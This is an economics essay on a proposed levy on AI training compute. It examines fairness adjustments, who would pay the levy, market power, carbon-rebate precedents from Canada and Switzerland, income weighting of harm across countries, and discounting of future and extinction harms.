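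### Whether a poor measure excuses an adjustment for fairness

Taking a few cents off the levy for poorer customers can do further damage even if the levy is already wrong for every developer, as the two developers show. Suppose they can vary the size of their runs, and each cuts its training compute by 10 million units of 10¹⁸ FLOP for every cent of levy. A rate of 20 cents is 16 cents too low for the open model and 16 cents too high for the guarded one. Together, these errors cost about $25.6 million.

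Cutting the rate to 15 cents reduces the overcharge on the guarded model but increases the undercharge on the open one. The second effect is larger, so the total cost rises by $2.5 million to $28.1 million. The same cut would add exactly as much if both models did 20 cents of harm. The poor measure therefore doesn't change the cost of the fairness adjustment, as long as the original rate was the best single rate. The income tax can still help poorer customers without this cost.

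A cut would do some good if the starting rate were too high. If so much training moved abroad that the best national rate was 8 cents, cutting the levy from 20 cents to 15 would be an improvement. But relocation would justify that cut just as much if every customer were rich. If the levy were too low because better algorithms had made each unit of compute more dangerous, the same 5-cent cut would make the error worse.

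## Who would pay the levy, and whether they would be compensated

The case for helping poorer customers through the income tax assumes that customers pay the levy. In the two-earner example, customers pay all of it because prices rise by the full 10 percent. Some developers might not be able to raise their prices at all, in which case their customers would need no help.

A developer that owes $100 million for a training run can try to recover the money from suppliers, staff or customers. Its shareholders lose whatever it fails to recover. Chip makers and cloud companies would suffer if the levy reduced demand for their products, but frontier training is only one use of a chip. If a developer rents 10,000 fewer chips for training, the cloud company can rent them to someone who answers users' questions or forecasts the weather, and it has to lower its price only if those customers are less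 keen to have them. A tax on every chip would leave it no such way out. Researchers who know how to manage a large training run might earn less, though few of them are poor. (The effects on wages in other industries depend on how companies use AI.)

Many of the customers are companies, which would pass most of their higher AI costs on to households, as insurers do through their premiums. Some of those households are abroad. Google earns less than half of its revenue in the United States, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. If AI developers come to earn a similar share of their revenue abroad, more than half of any price increase from an American levy would fall on people there, whom an American tax cut couldn't compensate.

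### A charge on training and a charge on use

A developer pays the levy once per training run, however many customers it serves, whereas a tax on subscriptions applies to every customer. How much this difference matters depends on competition. In two hypothetical markets, each developer spends $500 million a year training a new model and charges $200 a year for a subscription that costs $100 to serve. The levy is 20 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $100 million for a run the size of Grok 4.

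In the competitive market, ten developers sell models that customers can't tell apart, and each has enough computers to serve 5 million people. Each takes in $1 billion a year and spends all of it, so none earns any rent. With the levy, each loses $100 million a year at the old price of $200, and one stops training. The other nine can serve only 45 million people, so the price rises until 5 million customers drop out, which in this example happens at $220. Each remaining developer then collects an extra $100 million and breaks even. Customers pay the whole levy, but only because one developer stopped training. A $20 tax on each subscription would lead to the same price.

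In the other market there are only four developers, and each has 10 million customers who prefer its model. Each developer charges $200, which is $100 more than a customer costs to serve, so it earns $1 billion before the cost of training and $500 million after it. This $500 million is rent. If a developer raised its price to $210, it would lose a million customers and earn $110 from each of the remaining 9 million. If it cut its price to $190, it would gain a million and earn $90 from each of 11 million. Either change would reduce its earnings before training to $990 million, so $200 is the best price. It remains the best price with the levy, because the levy doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has. Shareholders therefore lose $100 million per developer, and customers lose nothing.

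A $10 tax on each subscription would raise the best price to $205. Customers would pay about $48 million more per developer, even though the tax would bring in slightly less than the levy.

Rents do not fully protect customers from the levy. A levy above $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would take more than the $500 million that each developer earns, so some would stop training and their customers would have to use a model they like less. Even a small levy would affect customers somewhat, because a developer can owe less by training with less compute and selling a slightly worse model. The levy reduces risk by getting developers to train less, so risk would not fall if shareholders paid it in full and nobody trained any less.

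### Which market AI resembles

The market for AI models has become less concentrated, though a few companies still dominate it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that between early 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent and the four largest companies' combined share fell from about 95 to 81 percent. On a standard index of concentration, this is like going from two equal-sized companies to five.

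Some of these companies have earned large margins, at least for a while. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* notes that DeepSeek's first reasoning model cost 96 percent less to use than OpenAI's o1, and concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. A cheaper design could explain part of the gap. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes an experimental marketplace in which providers bid to answer users' questions. The winner's margin depends on how much cheaper it is than the runner-up, and ranged from 10 to 71 percent across tasks and quality requirements. But the bids cover only the cost of answering, so a margin of 40 percent might only repay the cost of training, as it does in the competitive market above.

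The only direct evidence on whether developers pass training costs on to customers is weak. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that, across 18 models, those that cost 1 percent more to train cost about 0.43 percent more to use, and concludes that developers pass on only part of their training costs. That doesn't follow. In the competitive example, customers pay all of the developer's costs, but a 1 percent rise in training costs would raise the price by only 0.5 percent, because training makes up half of the price. The estimate is also barely distinguishable from zero, and models that cost more to train are usually better, which would raise their price anyway.

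For now, investors may be paying more of AI companies' costs than customers are. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow quickly. If so, their investors would probably absorb a small levy too, until the companies put profit ahead of growth.

### Whether the levy would be regressive

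If shareholders pay, the levy falls mostly on the rich. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public stock in the United States is above 0.9, compared with 0.75 for all wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the stock in equal shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

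The table uses the earlier example of two people who earn $40,000 and $200,000, and the $320 levy they would pay if neither changed what they bought. The higher earner is assumed to own 95 percent of the shares in AI companies.

| Part of the levy that customers pay | Cost to the lower earner | Cost to the higher earner |
|---|---|---|
| All | $80 (0.20% of income) | $240 (0.12%) |
| 58% | $53 (0.13%) | $267 (0.13%) |
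| 25% | $32 (0.08%) | $288 (0.14%) |
| None | $16 (0.04%) | $304 (0.15%) |

On these figures, the levy is regressive only if customers pay more than about 58 percent of it. The true threshold could be higher or lower, because some retired people have low incomes but many shares, and workers own some technology stock through their pensions. My guess is that a levy of 20 cents isn't regressive at present, because the largest developers could pay it out of their margins or their investors' money, but a levy large enough to drive developers out of the market might be.

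This weakens the case for a discount meant to help poor customers. In the market with four developers, cutting the levy from 20 cents to 15 would give each developer's shareholders $25 million and leave the price of a subscription at $200.

### Buchanan's argument for a lower rate

Market power can also justify a lower levy on efficiency grounds, as in the example of a compute company that charged $13 for a machine translation. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that because a monopolist already limits sales to keep its price high, taxing its pollution at the full damage may harm its customers more than it helps the neighbours.

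For example, serving another customer costs each of the four developers $100, but they charge $200, so people who would pay $150 go without. If each customer's use of AI did $40 of harm, the right price would be $140, and a tax on subscriptions would push the price further above that. But Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, compared competition, monopoly and a market with a few firms, and found that a corrective tax can still do good under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small.

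A levy on training doesn't change the price of a subscription, so it doesn't make this problem worse. Developers could just as easily train too much as too little, and Buchanan's argument would apply to the levy only if they trained too little. Suppose a developer could spend another $10 million on compute for a run, adding $2 million of expected harm. If the improvement is worth $9 million to the developer and another $6 million to its customers, the developer won't make it, even though society would gain $3 million. A levy would discourage the developer further.

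Now suppose the improvement would earn the developer $14 million, including $8 million in profit taken from rivals, and customers would gain $3 million. A $2 million levy would be too low, because the developer would still go ahead even though society would lose $3 million.

AI in 2026 looks more like the second case. OpenAI lost nearly half of its market share in three years, while DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months, so much of the reward for a better model seems to come from winning other developers' customers. Buchanan's argument is therefore a weak reason to discount the levy on frontier training. It would be stronger if one developer got so far ahead that it had few customers left to win from rivals.

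*The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* adds that the best emissions tax also depends on the market power of the companies that sell pollution controls. The closest equivalent in AI would be companies that test models for safety. If developers got part of the levy back for models that pass, and testing companies used their market power to overcharge, the government might have to offer developers a larger refund to get them to have their models tested.

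### If the tax cut never comes

The main practical objection to Kaplow's argument is that a legislature might introduce the levy without the accompanying income tax cuts. A 10 percent levy that customers pay in full would then cost the lower earner $76 a year and the higher earner $228, while the lower risk is worth only $8 and $24 to them. The treasury would have $288, which it could spend on anything.

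Suppose it spends the whole $288 on a tax cut for the higher earner. The higher earner ends up $84 better off and the lower earner $68 worse off, which is still a net gain of $16. But a policy-maker who values a dollar for the lower earner at least 25 percent more than a dollar for the higher earner would prefer no levy.

Kaplow replies that a legislature shouldn't adjust each policy to make up for flaws in the tax system. The package in this example combines a levy and fair tax cuts, which together leave each person $8 better off, with a transfer of $76 from the poorer person to the richer one. The legislature can make that transfer without a levy, or avoid it by choosing a different tax cut. Governments also make thousands of decisions that slightly help or hurt the poor, from bus timetables to drug patents. Adjusting every one would waste something each time, and many of the effects on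 the poor would have cancelled out anyway.

This seems right when the legislature can decide the two matters separately. It is less convincing if the levy can pass only with a tax cut for high earners attached. The choice is then between that package and no levy, and a policy-maker who cares about the poor may reasonably vote against the package. Even then, a lower levy rate helps only if it also shrinks the unfair tax cut.

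Craig and colleagues warn that, outside Kaplow's special conditions, taxing the winners to compensate the losers might waste more than the levy gains by reducing harm. They still treat the amount of compensation and the rate of a corrective tax as separate questions.

Compensation for customers would also compete with other uses of the revenue. *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?* (Marron and Morris, 2016) lists four uses: offsetting the burden of the tax, furthering its goal, compensating people harmed by the taxed activity, and paying for unrelated priorities. For a compute levy, these might be an income tax credit, safety research, a disaster fund and the general budget. Faivre and Cen warn that the money can go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for a purpose, although this makes it harder to respond when needs change.

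### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

Canada tried compensation on a large scale. In 2019 the federal government began charging for the carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. The charge started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne and reached 80 by 2024, when the government was returning 93 percent of the proceeds to households. A family's rebate depended on its size and province, not on how much fuel it used, and rural families got a supplement. The last quarterly payment gave a family of four between $220 and $456 before the supplement, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

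The rebate more than covered the charge for most poor families. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024) used household spending data and a model of how the charge affects other prices to project the effects in 2030–31, when the charge was due to reach $170 a tonne. If only the charge, the sales tax on it and the rebate are counted, the average household would gain in every province covered, and the poorest fifth in Saskatchewan would gain 4.5 percent of their disposable income.

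If the estimates include lost wages and investment income, the average household in every province would lose. The poorest fifth in Saskatchewan would still gain 4 percent, while the richest fifth there would lose 1.8 percent. Neither set of figures includes the benefits of lower emissions. The Parliamentary Budget Officer also corrected its 2022 and 2023 reports, which had mistakenly included the economic cost of a separate carbon price on industry.

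Many Canadians didn't know how much they were getting in rebates. Political scientists surveyed the same people in five provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Soon after the first rebates, 55 percent of respondents in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess was $149 in Ontario, where the true average was $217, and $268 in Saskatchewan, where it was $444. Later, the researchers showed half of a group of 605 people a mock tax return showing their own rebate. Support for the policy didn't rise, and these people became more likely to think they paid more than they got back.

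The OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding* reports that research by the Canadian government also found low awareness, and that support for carbon pricing fell from December 2022. The government set the fuel charge to zero on 1 April 2025 and sent out the final rebates later that month. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) explains that it then proposed to repeal the charge permanently. In July the government cut the lowest income tax rate from 15 to 14 percent.

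*From Rebate to Rate Cut* (Shiell and Dahir, 2025) estimates the effect of these changes on households in 2026. The tax cut is worth less than $40 a year to the average household in the poorest fifth, because these households pay little income tax, and more than $600 to the average household in the richest fifth. When the loss of the rebate and the end of the charge are included, the poorest fifth are between $289 and $934 a year worse off, depending on the province, and the richest fifth are between $1,979 and $4,057 better off.

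Canada ended its corrective tax and the compensation together. Kaplow's critics fear a somewhat different outcome, in which a government keeps the tax and drops the compensation. Canada's experience shows that a generous rebate may fail to protect a tax from repeal. It also shows that an ordinary cut in tax rates would not provide the compensation that Kaplow's proof requires, because people who owe no income tax would need a payment or a refundable credit.

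Switzerland's rebate has lasted much longer. The country has taxed the carbon in heating fuels since 2008, and the rate has been 120 francs a tonne since 2022. The levy raises about 1.2 billion francs a year. Two-thirds of this goes back to the public and businesses, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO₂ levy for private individuals* (2025). Every resident with compulsory health insurance gets the same amount off their premium.

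Few people notice this discount either. In a survey of 1,050 Swiss residents in December 2019, only 12 percent knew that the public got money back. The researchers asked half the respondents to find their insurance forms and then showed them the refund on a sample form. This modestly increased support for the existing levy, but not for a higher one. A parliamentary committee has since proposed paying households directly, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council examines new method for refunding the CO2 tax*. The present method costs only 20 centimes per person, though.

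A compute levy would probably be even less visible. It would be more like Canada's carbon price for large industrial emitters, which households never see on a bill and which the government kept when it abolished the fuel charge. A hidden levy may be easier to keep, but people who don't know they are paying it are unlikely to demand compensation.

The sums could also be too small to justify a separate rebate. A $100 million levy on one training run comes to 29 cents per American, and distributing the money would use up most of that if it cost as much per person as it does in Switzerland. With 100 such runs a year, the refund would be about $29 per person. For a small levy, it makes more sense for a legislature to include the compensation in its next general tax change.

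### Revenue that shrinks when the levy works

Gordon and Patel's point that a tax can shrink its own base applies well beyond AI. The Tax Foundation makes the same point about taxes on unhealthy products such as cigarettes. Taxes on motoring in the United Kingdom raise about £40 billion a year, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects nearly all of this revenue to disappear over the next few decades if the country meets its 2050 net-zero emissions target.

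Refunds can also shrink. Each insured person in Switzerland received 87 francs from environmental levies in 2021, according to the health insurer Helsana. The 2026 refund is 61.80 francs, according to the Federal Office for the Environment, even though the charge per tonne of carbon has risen. This may be partly because people are burning less fuel.

This is no problem if the refund is meant to offset the levy, because people who get less back have also paid less. It becomes a problem if the government has promised the money for something else. Suppose that without a levy, developers would do the equivalent of 100 Grok 4-sized training runs a year, and each cent of levy eliminates one. At 20 cents they do 80 runs and pay $8 billion, which the government spends on a programme for workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Then better algorithms halve the compute that every model needs. The levy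 now raises only $4 billion, while the number of people in the programme may be growing.

The government could try raising the rate. At 40 cents, developers would do the equivalent of 30 of the original runs and pay $6 billion. At 50 cents they would pay $6.25 billion, the most any rate could raise. The programme would still be short of money, and if the harm from each unit of compute were still 20 cents, the levy would be two and a half times marginal damage.

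Growiec and colleagues also doubt that a tax on AI services could fund transfers for long. In their model, if AI can do every important task, nearly all income eventually comes from computers and robots, and hardly any from the software itself. They favour giving everyone a share in the ownership of capital, or an equal payment that comes from taxes on capital and grows with it. They caution that owners might move their capital abroad unless countries cooperate. In their analysis, a tax on capital reduces inequality if everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, but increases it if the proceeds subsidize AI.

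A government that relied on the levy to fund transfers would lose revenue whenever it stopped a dangerous training run. It would do better to fund the transfers from a broader tax and to let any refund of the levy vary with what developers pay.

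## How harm to poorer, foreign and future people is counted

The people who pay a levy are easier to identify than the people a catastrophe would hurt. Suppose a pandemic would kill 500,000 people who earn $80,000 a year and 5 million people in poorer countries who earn $8,000. Suppose also that a training run the size of Grok 4's raises the probability of that pandemic by 1 in 100,000. The run then causes 5 expected deaths in the richer group and 50 in the poorer one. To charge the developer for marginal damage, an economist has to put a dollar value on these deaths.

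One method, which Kaplow uses, adds up what each person would pay to avoid the risk. Poorer people can pay less, so suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million in the richer group and $1 million in the poorer one. The run does $50 million of expected damage to each group, which is 5 expected deaths in the richer group and 50 in the poorer one. The levy is then 20 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Another method uses the same value for every life. At $10 million each, the damage is $550 million and the levy is $1.10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

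A third method weights each person's dollars by income, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, it is worth ten times as much to the person on $8,000 as to someone on $80,000. Multiplying the poorer person's $1 million by ten makes the two lives count equally. But the value of a dollar may fall faster as income rises. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 1, the weight is 10 to the power of 1.5, or about 32, and the poorer person's life counts for about $32 million.

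| Method | Life of a person on $80,000 | Life of a person on $8,000 | Levy per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the richer country | $10 million | Nothing | 10 cents |
| What each person would pay | $10 million | $1 million | 20 cents |
| One value for every life | $10 million | $10 million | $1.10 |
| Income weights, elasticity of 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $1.10 |
| Income weights, elasticity of 1.5 | $10 million | $32 million | $3.26 |

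A legislator who wants a levy "at marginal damage" with no distributional adjustment still has to choose a row. Adding up what people would pay treats one death in the richer group as equal to ten in the poorer group, though it looks neutral because nobody picks a weight.

Acland and Greenberg, in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, defend weights as a correction to a faulty measurement. They argue that adjusting for how much a dollar is worth to different people involves no value judgment, while caring more about a poor person's wellbeing than a rich person's does, and they would keep the two separate. But nobody can observe how much more a dollar means to one person than to another. The usual weights rely on the reasonable but unmeasured assumption that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income.

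Lives also come out equal in value in the fourth row only because of the figures used. If what people with incomes of $8,000 would pay for safety implied a VSL of $2.5 million, the same weight of ten would value each of their lives at $25 million.

### What British and American officials do

British government departments must use HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* to assess major spending and regulation. Its formula for a group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A group on half the median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted results. Freeman and Groom (2026) found that departments use the weights inconsistently in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, independent advice that the Treasury commissioned. They recommend using the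 weights routinely, with a power of 1.25.

The Green Book covers only residents of the United Kingdom, apart from special cases such as foreign aid projects. A British levy designed by these rules would give extra weight to harm to a poor person in Glasgow but usually wouldn't count harm to a much poorer person in Lagos.

The United States briefly had a similar formula. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide for agencies that assess regulations, to let them use weights with a power of 1.4. The revision also explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Agencies were not to apply the weights to deaths, because they already used the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everybody, and the Circular treated this as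 having the weights built in.

The economist Kip Viscusi reviewed the draft for the government and advised it to drop the weights and to report domestic benefits alongside any global ones. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that weighting losses of property could be very wasteful. If a flood would cost a household on half the median income $10,000, a weight of 2.6 could justify spending $26,000 to prevent it, though the household would rather have $15,000 in cash. Viscusi also disputes the claim that using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) already builds in the weights for deaths. That is true only if people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income as fast as the worth of a dollar falls, and Viscusi thinks the evidence shows that it rises more slowly.

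The revised Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the Trump administration withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 text of a companion guide for federal programmes. Agencies had little time to try the weights. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, appeared only in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), which still supports the method. These circulars do not bind Congress, which could base a compute levy on any row of the table.

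### When one treasury covers everyone

Kaplow's argument gives a reason not to use weights within one country, because the income tax can offset any unevenness in a corrective tax's costs and benefits. He recognizes that the benefits can be uneven, since richer people may put a higher dollar value on a safer environment.

In the earlier example, the reduction in risk was worth $8 to the person earning $40,000 and $24 to the person earning $200,000. Suppose a legislator multiplies the lower earner's $8 by five because her income is a fifth of the other's. The total benefit now appears to be $64 instead of $32, so the legislator doubles the levy from 10 to 20 percent.

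The two people then give up another $80 and $240 worth of AI products, which they valued at about five cents per dollar more than the full cost, including the harm. Even if the treasury refunds all the levy each of them pays, the increase leaves the lower earner $4 worse off and the higher earner $12 worse off. The lower earner gets another $8 of safety but loses $12 of benefit from the products. The legislator added the weight for her sake, but a government that wants to do more for her can give her money.

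As with AI subscriptions, the offset works only on average at each income, because a healthy 20-year-old may value the safety less than someone with weak lungs does. Income-based weights wouldn't fix this either.

### When the victims live in another country

This argument requires a government that can tax or pay everyone affected. Suppose that a cut in American training would cost $5 to someone who earns $80,000 a year, and would spare someone abroad who earns $8,000 a risk that she would pay $2 to avoid. A government that could tax and pay both people could instead allow the training and transfer $3 from the richer person to the poorer one. The richer person would lose $3 instead of $5, and the poorer person would gain $3 instead of $2.

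The two people have no shared government to transfer money between them. If nobody makes the payment, the only choice is whether to make the cut. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person, her $2 gain outweighs the other's $5 loss, so making the cut is better. The weights here substitute for a transfer that nobody makes, which they don't have to do within a country.

The economists Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal made this point about carbon in 1994. The usual advice is that every country should face the same price per tonne, so that the cheapest cuts happen first. They showed that this is right only if rich countries also make the appropriate transfers to poor ones. Without transfers, rich countries should make cuts that cost more per tonne than those in poor countries. Agnar Sandmo later developed similar reasoning in work on global public economics. Applied to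 the pandemic example with an elasticity of 1, it gives a levy of $1.10 in a country where people earn $80,000 and 11 cents in one where they earn $8,000, for identical runs. (A gap that wide would also give developers a strong reason to move.)

Climate economists run into the same issue when they weight damage by income and then convert it back to money. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, by Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, found that weighted estimates differ about a hundredfold depending on which region's dollars they use. The estimates describe the same harm, just as the $1.10 and the 11 cents describe the same deaths, first in richer people's dollars and then in poorer people's. The right figure is the one in the dollars of the people who would bear the cost of cutting back. The paper also found that an estimate can more than double if it counts damage by country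 instead of by large region, because regional averages hide the poorest countries.

The social cost of carbon is the total damage from emitting one more tonne. Earlier weighted estimates used a single number for aversion to inequality. A higher number gives more weight to poor people today but less to people in the future, who will probably be richer. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, separate these effects by using one number for inequality between places and another for inequality over time. In their central estimate, weighting raises the social cost of carbon about 2.5 times from an American perspective, a smaller effect than earlier studies found. Weighting lowers it from the perspective of a poor region.

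This doesn't justify multiplying a compute levy by 2.5, because the figure reflects where climate damage falls, and damage from AI disasters could be distributed quite differently. But their reason for looking across borders still applies. They observe that countries typically have institutions that can deal with inequality, while larger regions typically don't.

Someone who agrees with Kaplow could answer that Americans can give foreign aid instead. If they are willing to give up $5 to provide a benefit that a person abroad values at $2, they could send her the $5, and she would prefer it. I find this convincing where a legislature would send the money. It is weaker where voters resist aid but accept that they shouldn't endanger people in other countries for their own profit, which seems to me a common and defensible view.

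A treaty could also provide the missing transfer. In the pandemic example, the United States could charge 20 cents, collect $100 million and send $50 million of it to the poorer countries. If the money reached the people at risk and not just their governments, it would fully compensate them by their own valuation, and the levy would not need to rise to $1.10. Many people would still object to a rule that lets a rich country endanger poor people at a tenth of the price it puts on endangering its own citizens, even if the poor people agreed.

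### Extinction and smaller disasters

Extinction would kill everyone, so it raises fewer questions about who is most exposed. Within one country, adding up what each person would pay to avoid the risk gives nearly the same result as valuing every life at the national average. Jones's model of one typical person is a reasonable simplification for this case.

How lives are valued matters again once foreigners are included. The earlier charge of $6.80, for a run that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, counted only American lives. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if people everywhere would pay the same share of their income for safety, including foreigners multiplies the charge by about four. Valuing all 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each multiplies it by 24.

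| Whose lives count, and at what value | Risk of one in a million | Risk of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, at $10 million | $6.80 | 6.8 cents |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | About $27 | About 27 cents |
| Everyone, at $10 million | $164 | $1.64 |

Even if every life is given the same value, someone still has to choose that value. The second row is equivalent to valuing every life, including American lives, at a world average of about $1.7 million.

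Smaller disasters can cause greater losses among either the poor or the rich. A pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospitals, so weighting by income would raise the charge a lot. A cyberattack on banks would cost rich people more dollars. If it took 1 percent of everyone's income, a person earning $80,000 would lose $800 and a person earning $8,000 would lose $80, and weighting with an elasticity of 1 would count these losses the same. An economist therefore needs a forecast of which disasters a training run makes more likely and where they would strike, and current estimates of total AI risk provide neither.

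Smaller disasters also leave survivors whom other countries could help afterwards. For extinction, any compensation would have to come first.

### Harm that comes later

Economists usually give harm less weight the later it occurs. British officials reduce its weight by 3.5 percent for each year of delay. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds this rate from 0.5 percent for impatience, 2 percent because people will probably be richer and benefit less from an extra pound, and 1 percent for unpredictable catastrophes. For illness and death, officials leave out the 2 percent and use a rate of 1.5 percent, because a year of life will be worth as much to a richer person as to a poorer one. Both rates fall after 30 years to allow for uncertainty about the distant future.

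The 1 percent discount for catastrophes is awkward to apply to a levy on catastrophic risk. It discounts the future because a catastrophe might prevent it, so a policy that makes catastrophe less likely ought to reduce the discount.

Freeman and Groom would keep an extra 1 percent for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to come when the economy is doing well, but subtract half a percent for protection against disasters, which helps most when people are poorest. Their discount rates for the first 30 years are 3 percent for ordinary projects and 1.5 percent for disaster protection. They give pandemic preparedness as an example of disaster protection, and a levy that made an engineered pandemic less likely would seem to qualify for the lower rate too.

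| Value today of $1 of harm | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British standard rate | 71 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| British rate for health and life | 86 cents | 50 cents | 28 cents |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 74 cents | 25 cents | 8 cents |
| Freeman and Groom, disaster protection | 86 cents | 52 cents | 34 cents |

The choice of discount rate has little effect on a levy if most of the danger lies in the next ten years, but it matters much more if the harm is slow or lasting. In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 used 2 percent, while the restored 2003 version advises agencies to try both 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, $1 of harm in 50 years counts for about 3 cents today.

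Impatience is the most disputed part of the discount rate. The Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, concluded that discounting for impatience is indefensible when present people impose large and irreversible losses on future people. The Treasury therefore asks for a second calculation without impatience when a project's effects last more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would have officials replace this calculation with a list of undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can openly discuss fairness between generations. For effects more than about 125 years away, they would abandon standard rates and analyse people's wellbeing directly.

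Within a country, public debt can do some of what the income tax does in Kaplow's proof. If a levy costs people today $5 billion and spares their grandchildren harm worth $8 billion, the government can borrow $6 billion, give it to people today, and leave the grandchildren to repay it with interest. If the $8 billion is discounted to today at the government's borrowing rate, both generations gain, and future people need no special weight. This works only if there are grandchildren to repay the debt, so it does not apply to harm that would leave none.

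### People who would never be born

Human extinction would also prevent every later birth. Some philosophers think this is the worst part of it. Others think that a person who never exists loses nothing, so only the deaths should count. Jones shows how to account for either view by adding a separate term for future generations to the value of people's remaining lives.

About 3.6 million Americans are born each year. The table adds the births that an extinction would prevent, at $10 million each, to the deaths of Americans alive today. The run again raises the chance of extinction by one in a million.

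| How future births count | Levy per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Not at all | $6.80 |
| Discounted at 3 percent a year | $9.20 |
| Discounted at 1.5 percent | $11.60 |
| Discounted at 0.5 percent | $21.20 |
| Discounted at 0.1 percent | About $79 |
| Undiscounted, for 200,000 years | About $14,400 |

At the discount rates governments normally use, counting future people raises the levy by a third to three-quarters. A twofold error in the estimated probability of extinction would have a larger effect, and forecasters could easily be wrong by far more than a factor of two. A legislator who uses ordinary rates therefore doesn't need to settle whether future people should count before setting a levy.

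At very low discount rates, harm to future people accounts for nearly all of the levy. Even someone who rejects discounting for impatience should discount for the chance that humanity would have died out anyway. If that chance were one in 1,000 every year, the discount rate would be 0.1 percent and the levy about $79. The last row assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for 200,000 years, in line with Growiec and Prettner's estimate for a world with only natural disasters. The resulting levy of $14,400 would amount to a ban on any run with this level of risk, since Grok 4 cost about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP to train.

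The same multiplication applies to benefits. If a run also helped researchers prevent another cause of extinction, counting future people would raise the value of that help as much as it raises the damage. It would add much less to the value of cheaper software or a treatment that arrives three months sooner. A legislator who gives great weight to future people should therefore care most about whether a run raises or lowers humanity's overall chance of survival. If the run raises that chance, the calculation that led to a ban would instead support an enormous subsidy.
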